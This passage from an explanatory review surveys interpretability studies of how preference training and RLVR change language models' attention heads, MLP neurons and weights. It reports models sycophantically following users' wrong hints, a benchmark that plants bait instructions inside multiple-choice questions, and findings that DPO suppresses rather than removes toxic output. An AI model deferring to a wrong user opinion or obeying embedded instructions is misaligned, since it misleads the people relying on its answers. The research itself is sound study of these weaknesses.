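The total attention on a hint doesn't reliably show how much the hint affects a model. After RLVR, both Tulu and OLMo followed hints more. But among the heads that tend to attend to the hinted letter, attention to the hint's text rose in Tulu and fell slightly in OLMo.

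### Training against an instruction

Preference training can also make a model resist misleading text, if the preferences favour resistance. *OI-Bench* adds a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, with an instruction to choose that option and sometimes a threat that any other choice will score zero. Although the instruction is hidden in the question and isn't a user's opinion, it tests a similar weakness.

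The researchers behind the benchmark trained Qwen3-8B with two methods. For DPO, they preferred responses that had ignored or rejected the instruction to responses that had followed it or been influenced by it. For PPO, another language model scored each response from 0 to 3 for resistance, regardless of whether the answer was correct. AI judges supplied the labels for both. The table shows how often the extra option turned a correct answer into a wrong one, on the benchmark and on two other tasks:

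| Model | *OI-Bench* | Choosing a tool | Judging responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.3% | 13.0% | 17.8% |
| After DPO | 15.4% | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| After PPO | 14.3% | 4.7% | 10.3% |

A system prompt that warned the model about bait options made matters worse on the benchmark, at 31.3%.

Before training, many heads in the deeper layers responded more strongly to the extra option than to the average of the other four. PPO and DPO both reduced this difference. PPO reduced it across many heads, while DPO left it concentrated in fewer. The extra option is often longer than the others, which could explain some of the original difference but not the change after training, since the prompts were the same. The maps are consistent with training having turned attention away from the instruction, but the model's choice of option may instead have caused the change in attention.

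### Ignoring hints has a cost

If attention to hints causes sycophancy, reducing that attention should make a model less sycophantic. Gupta and colleagues divided the attention weight on the hint by ten, before rescaling, in every layer of the tuned version of Gemma-2-2b. Without a hint, the model chose a particular wrong option 14% of the time. With a user's opinion as the hint, it did so 84% of the time. Reducing attention to the hint lowered this to 31%, removing about three quarters of the increase.

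The same intervention did almost as much damage when the user was right. A correct opinion raised accuracy from 57% to 98%, but only to 67% with reduced attention. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the intervention removed 85% of the harm from wrong hints and 60% of the benefit from correct ones.

The intervention cannot do better, because it multiplies the weight on "I think the answer is B" by the same factor whether B is right or wrong. Suppose a model's own knowledge adds 1 to the score of the correct answer relative to the alternative, and a user's opinion adds 2 to the answer the user names. The model is right with probability σ(3), or 95%, if the user is right, and σ(−1), or 27%, if the user is wrong. If the opinion adds only 0.2, these become 77% and 69%. Which setting is better depends on the users:

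| Share of users who are right | Accuracy with the full effect | Accuracy with a tenth of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 73% |
| 90% | 88% | 76% |

A model needs to account for how reliable a hint is, and attention to the hint is not enough to do this. In one test, the user said they knew nothing about the topic and were almost certainly wrong, then named an option. Gemma-2-2b still chose that option 71% of the time.

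Sun and colleagues tried a more selective correction. They trained a small change to the keys of the heads that choose an option, so that these heads would favour the correct option over the one a misleading argument supported. Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 percentage points across four models, while about 95% of correct answers to prompts without an argument stayed the same. But in the factual questions used for training, the argument always supported a wrong option. The heads could have learned to discount any option an argument supports, which would make the model reject good arguments too.

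A model that works out the answer first can compare the hint with its own result. When Tulu 3 8B reasoned before answering, the share of its correct arithmetic answers that a wrong hint changed fell from 84% to 10%. On knowledge questions, where reasoning is less useful for checking the hint, the share fell only from 92% to 64%.

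## How much of the change lies outside attention?

Preference training changes MLP layers as well as attention heads, and for some behaviours the changes in MLP activity are enough to produce the effect. Most of the changed weights are also outside attention, because MLP layers hold most of a model's weights. The behavioural change can't be divided into separate percentages for attention and the rest, because each part takes the output of earlier parts as input. A head that copies different information can switch MLP neurons on or off, and a changed MLP layer can alter where later heads attend.

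### MLP layers: DPO and toxicity

The units of an MLP layer are called neurons. The dot product of the residual stream with a neuron's input vector determines the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the stream.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this description to study how DPO reduces toxic language. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic text and found the 128 neurons in GPT-2 Medium whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely. The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

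The toxic output vectors had hardly changed. Throughout the model, the cosine similarity between parameters before and after DPO was above 0.99. But the toxic neurons' activations had dropped, because the residual stream had shifted away from their input vectors. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to small changes in many neurons in earlier layers. For example, if the dot product of the residual stream and a toxic neuron's input vector is 1.5, and 2,000 earlier neurons each lower it by 0.001, it falls to −0.5 and the toxic neuron almost stops firing.

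In Llama 2 7B, where a second factor called a gate also controls each neuron, DPO made the toxic neurons less active but didn't remove them. When Lee and colleagues made the toxic neurons easier to activate, toxicity returned fully in GPT-2 and partly in Llama 2. They concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

A later paper with Lee as a co-author, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the vectors stay but found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the effect. The researchers gave the original model the average activations that chosen neurons have after DPO, leaving everything else alone. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores:

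| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All helpful neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the 256 most toxic neurons produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The last column covers every neuron whose contribution along the toxic direction fell during DPO, which is 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons. These include neurons that point towards toxicity and became less active, as well as neurons that point away from it and became more active.

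The remaining neurons moved the model slightly towards toxicity, so DPO's effect is the difference between two large, opposing sums. Patching left those neurons out, which helps explain why it reduced toxicity more than DPO in two models. However, patching also made the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap less with the real text, which DPO did not do.

These experiments show that a change in MLP activity can produce the drop in toxicity, but not that the change began in the MLP layers. A neuron's activation depends on the residual stream, which attention heads also write to. Lee and colleagues compared the shift in the stream only with changes in MLP vectors, so attention may also have contributed.

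### Layers: a peak in the middle

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) looked for the layers that matter most in Llama 3.2 1B by patching activations from Meta's instruction-tuned version into the base model, one whole layer at a time. Using 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human preference data, Chaudhury measured how much each patch raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The gain was concentrated around layer 8, counting the 16 layers from 0, while early and late layers contributed little.

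This is weak evidence that preference training acts on the middle layers of a model. Layer 8 may only be passing on changes from earlier layers, and patching a whole layer can't separate the effects of attention from those of the MLP. The paper describes the tuned model as a product of supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the difference, if any, comes from preference training.

In a second analysis, Chaudhury tried to predict the gain from how far the two models' activations differed at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation. But the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference at that layer went with a smaller gain.

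Gupta and colleagues found that middle layers mattered when they swapped attention patterns between checkpoints, though their experiment concerned misleading hints and RLVR. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that RLVR changes the most weights in the intermediate layers of 7-billion-parameter models, whereas other researchers have found weight changes spread almost evenly from the first layer to the last.

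### Representations: six algorithms compared

Different preference algorithms can change the residual stream in different ways. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model, ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss, and KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad.

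The researchers tested whether a linear probe could tell the preferred response from the rejected one, using the difference between their residual-stream vectors at the last token. The table sets the result beside each model's average score on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that another model grades out of ten:

| Algorithm | Effect on the probe | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
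| None | – | 6.33 | 7.35 | 4.84 |
| PPO | Little change | 6.23 | 7.37 | 4.94 |
| SimPO | Little change | 6.62 | 7.33 | 4.59 |
| GRPO | Better | 6.36 | 7.35 | 4.69 |
| KTO | Better | 6.31 | 7.28 | 4.70 |
| DPO | Worse in Llama and Qwen | 6.45 | 7.39 | 4.70 |
| ORPO | Worse in Llama and Qwen | 2.12 | 5.41 | 4.70 |

A probe's success is weak evidence of the quality of a model's answers. DPO made preferences harder for a probe to read from the residual stream in Llama and Qwen, yet both models scored slightly higher, and only ORPO clearly damaged them.

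The crosscoder results suggest that the probes were weaker because DPO rotated many of the features that the two versions shared and ORPO weakened many of them. The results from the separate sparse autoencoders are less reliable because, by the paper's figures, these autoencoders trained for about 98 steps, fewer than the 100 steps planned for raising the learning rate to its full value.

The study's design limits what it can show about MLP layers. Sinha and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes a matrix and trains a small correction to it. They applied it only to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads. The MLP weights could not change, so every difference in the residual stream must have started in attention, either in which tokens the heads attended to or in what they copied. Training all the weights might have produced other differences. All three models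 had already been instruction-tuned, so the results describe a further round of tuning rather than the step from a base model to an assistant. The researchers call their analysis diagnostic because they did not intervene on any head or MLP layer.

### Weights: how many change

For a direct count of what training changes, researchers compare the saved weights of two checkpoints. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Some of their results:

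| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Several | 6–15% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95% |
| PPO | Mistral 7B | 81% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 69% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86% |
| SFT on the model's own selected responses | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 91% |
| DPO on unfamiliar responses | Zephyr 7B | about 7% |

The last two rows show that the source of the responses matters more than the algorithm. If a model already gives the training responses a high probability, little has to change. The KL penalty made almost no difference. One GRPO model left 69.8% of its weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

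Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models matrix by matrix, one trained with DPO and the other with online reinforcement learning. In both, the updates were about equally sparse in the attention and MLP matrices, and only the normalisation layers stayed almost unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, from which the smaller Tulu model is derived, the MLP holds about four fifths of the weights in each layer. If the updates are spread evenly, roughly four fifths of the changed weights are therefore outside attention. This estimate counts the changed weights but does not measure their effects.

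The percentages also depend on how computers store numbers. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of gradients in RLVR were non-zero, yet about 99% of weights looked the same after each step. Models usually run in bfloat16, which has few significant digits and rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight.

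Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a typical step of 0.000003 is lost in rounding. Training programs usually keep a more precise copy of the weights, where small steps can add up. After about 20 such steps in the same direction, the weight rounds to the next bfloat16 value.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the sparsity of RLVR's weight updates a surface effect. Using a test suited to bfloat16, they found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. A higher learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity.

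Five RLVR runs from the same model changed many of the same weights, even though they used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrices, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, against 43% expected by chance. The MLP matrices showed a similar overlap. The updates also tended to avoid the weights that form a matrix's strongest patterns. SFT changed those weights more.

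However, the changed weights may not be special. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model, with slightly better average scores. But according to *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), training any one of many different random subsets of weights is enough for RLVR. If so, the fact that training one subset works doesn't show that the new behaviour had to be located there.

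### Why a small update can have a large effect

A neuron or a query adds up thousands of products, so tiny weight changes matter if they all shift the sum in the same direction. For example, if a row has 4,096 weights of magnitude 0.02 and the input's numbers are all 1 or −1, with signs unrelated to those of the weights, the dot product is typically about 0.02 × √4096, or 1.28, in magnitude. If training then changes each weight by 0.0005, a fortieth of its size, in the direction that matches the input's sign, the dot product changes by 4096 × 0.0005, or about 2.05, which is more than its typical size. The old and new rows would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.9997.

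Gradient descent produces changes of this kind because the gradient on such a row is a multiple of the input. On an unrelated input, the same update typically shifts the dot product by only 0.03. A small update can change a model's behaviour on the kind of text it trained on with little effect on its behaviour on most other text. If only a fifth of the weights moved, the dot product for the training input would still change by 0.41.

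How the update is organised matters as well as its size. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the LoRA updates from DPO and GRPO into components ranked by strength. Each component reads one direction of the matrix's input and writes along one direction of its output. There were up to 64 components per matrix, and they separated the strongest 16 from the rest.

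Researchers trained two DPO models on tasks with checkable answers, one mostly on tasks that needed short computations and the other on tasks that needed several steps. Adding only the 16 strongest components to the starting model clearly changed its behaviour, while adding only the others did little. When the researchers combined the strongest components of one run with the weaker ones of the other, the mixture behaved most like the run that supplied the strongest ones. The strongest components are by definition larger, so their size may explain part of the result.

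The weaker components were still needed during training. Models that could learn only through the strongest components did much worse than models trained the ordinary way, especially on unfamiliar tasks. The update's strength was also spread fairly widely across components. In one run, a measure of how many components carry that strength fell from 43.6 to 41.5 and ended at 42.0, out of a possible 64.

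This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that updates are nearly full rank, since rank counts every nonzero component, however weak. Zhang, Jin and colleagues state that their method doesn't locate the attention heads or MLP features involved.

### Thinking leakage

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows a training effect through weights, activations and attention heads in the same models. The training is RLVR on mathematics, not training on human preferences. The study used three Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. In the direct mode, the prompt ends with an empty thinking block, which has markers for the start and end of the reasoning but nothing between them.

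The researchers trained the models with GRPO only in the direct mode. On 90 competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" and "hmm" became ten times as common. The original model scored 74% on the same problems in its thinking mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suspected that the training had mostly brought back reasoning the model could already do, an effect they call thinking leakage.

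The researchers first multiplied the weight update by various factors. With the update tripled, the model wrote the end-of-thinking marker in 51% of its responses, although no thinking block was open and the reward did not depend on the marker. Accuracy peaked at 72%, below the 74% of the original thinking mode.

The next test exchanged part of the residual stream. Running the original model on the same text with each of the two prompt endings gave eight directions per layer that separate the modes. While one model wrote an answer, the other processed the same tokens, and the researchers replaced the first model's component along those directions with the second's in all layers but the last. Each setting in the table covers 180 responses:

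| Model writing the answer | Exchanged component | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 18.9% |
| Original | From the trained model | 30.0% |
| Trained | None | 41.1% |
| Trained | From the original model | 24.4% |

Restoring the original component in the trained model removed 75% of the gain. The same exchange along the eight directions in which activations vary most removed 22%, and along random directions it removed none of it. The reverse exchange is less convincing. It transferred 50% of the gain to the original model, compared with 25% for the eight directions of greatest variation, a difference of ten correct answers in 180.

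The two modes differ only in the few tokens of the empty block, and information about these tokens can reach later positions only through attention heads. In the original 8B model, the researchers prevented the 5% of heads that attended most to the empty block from attending to it. On a fixed set of texts, this moved the activations 78% of the way to the thinking mode, while doing the same to random heads moved them 3%.

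They then inserted the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original model. A single head in layer 18 produced 44% of the shift in activations that training had caused, and this head was among those that attended most strongly to the empty block. The three most effective heads in each of the three models were all among the 5% of heads that attended to the block most.

The change therefore passes through attention, but it may not be a change in attention patterns, since Zhu, Liu and colleagues did not swap the patterns separately. Exchanging eight directions doesn't settle this either, because both heads and MLP layers write along them. The head tests also measured activations rather than accuracy.

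Training might favour the thinking mode because of the reward. Among several answers to the same question, the correct ones looked slightly more like thinking-mode text. One GRPO step on such answers moved the activations towards that mode, but not when the researchers shuffled the advantages among the answers to each question.

### Reuse or reorganisation

Thinking leakage is the clearest case of training reusing an existing ability, and the work on toxicity is another. Gupta and Gupta's findings on context and Chen and colleagues' findings on user opinions also show important attention heads keeping their roles. The main evidence for deeper reorganisation comes from the rotated and weakened features that Sinha and colleagues observed, and from a study of the connections between a model's parts.

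That study, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), treated each path from one attention or MLP block to a later one as a connection. It used gradients to estimate how much removing each connection would change the model's loss on its own solutions to math problems. In three pairs of models, the versions trained with PPO or GRPO generally had stronger connections, with the strength spread more evenly. A fourth pair, trained with DPO, showed weak and inconsistent changes.

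The differences are modest and don't always have the same sign. For DeepSeekMath on one set of problems, the average strength rose by 4% to 19%, depending on how much of each solution the researchers included. On another set, it fell in three of four settings. Each model in a pair read its own solutions, so some of the difference may come from the text. The contrast with DPO rests on a single pair of models.

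The evidence for reuse is better because it comes from interventions that changed what models wrote. But the method is biased towards finding reuse, because researchers usually start from directions or heads in the original model. Prakash and colleagues found that this can miss parts that become important only during training.

The same change can also be both reuse and reorganisation. Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changed the activity of neurons throughout the MLP layers, which reuses the existing neurons but reorganises how they work together. Reuse was likely in the cases studied so far, since GPT-2 could already write harmless sentences and Qwen3 could already reason at length. Training a model on a skill it lacks would be a harder test of reuse.
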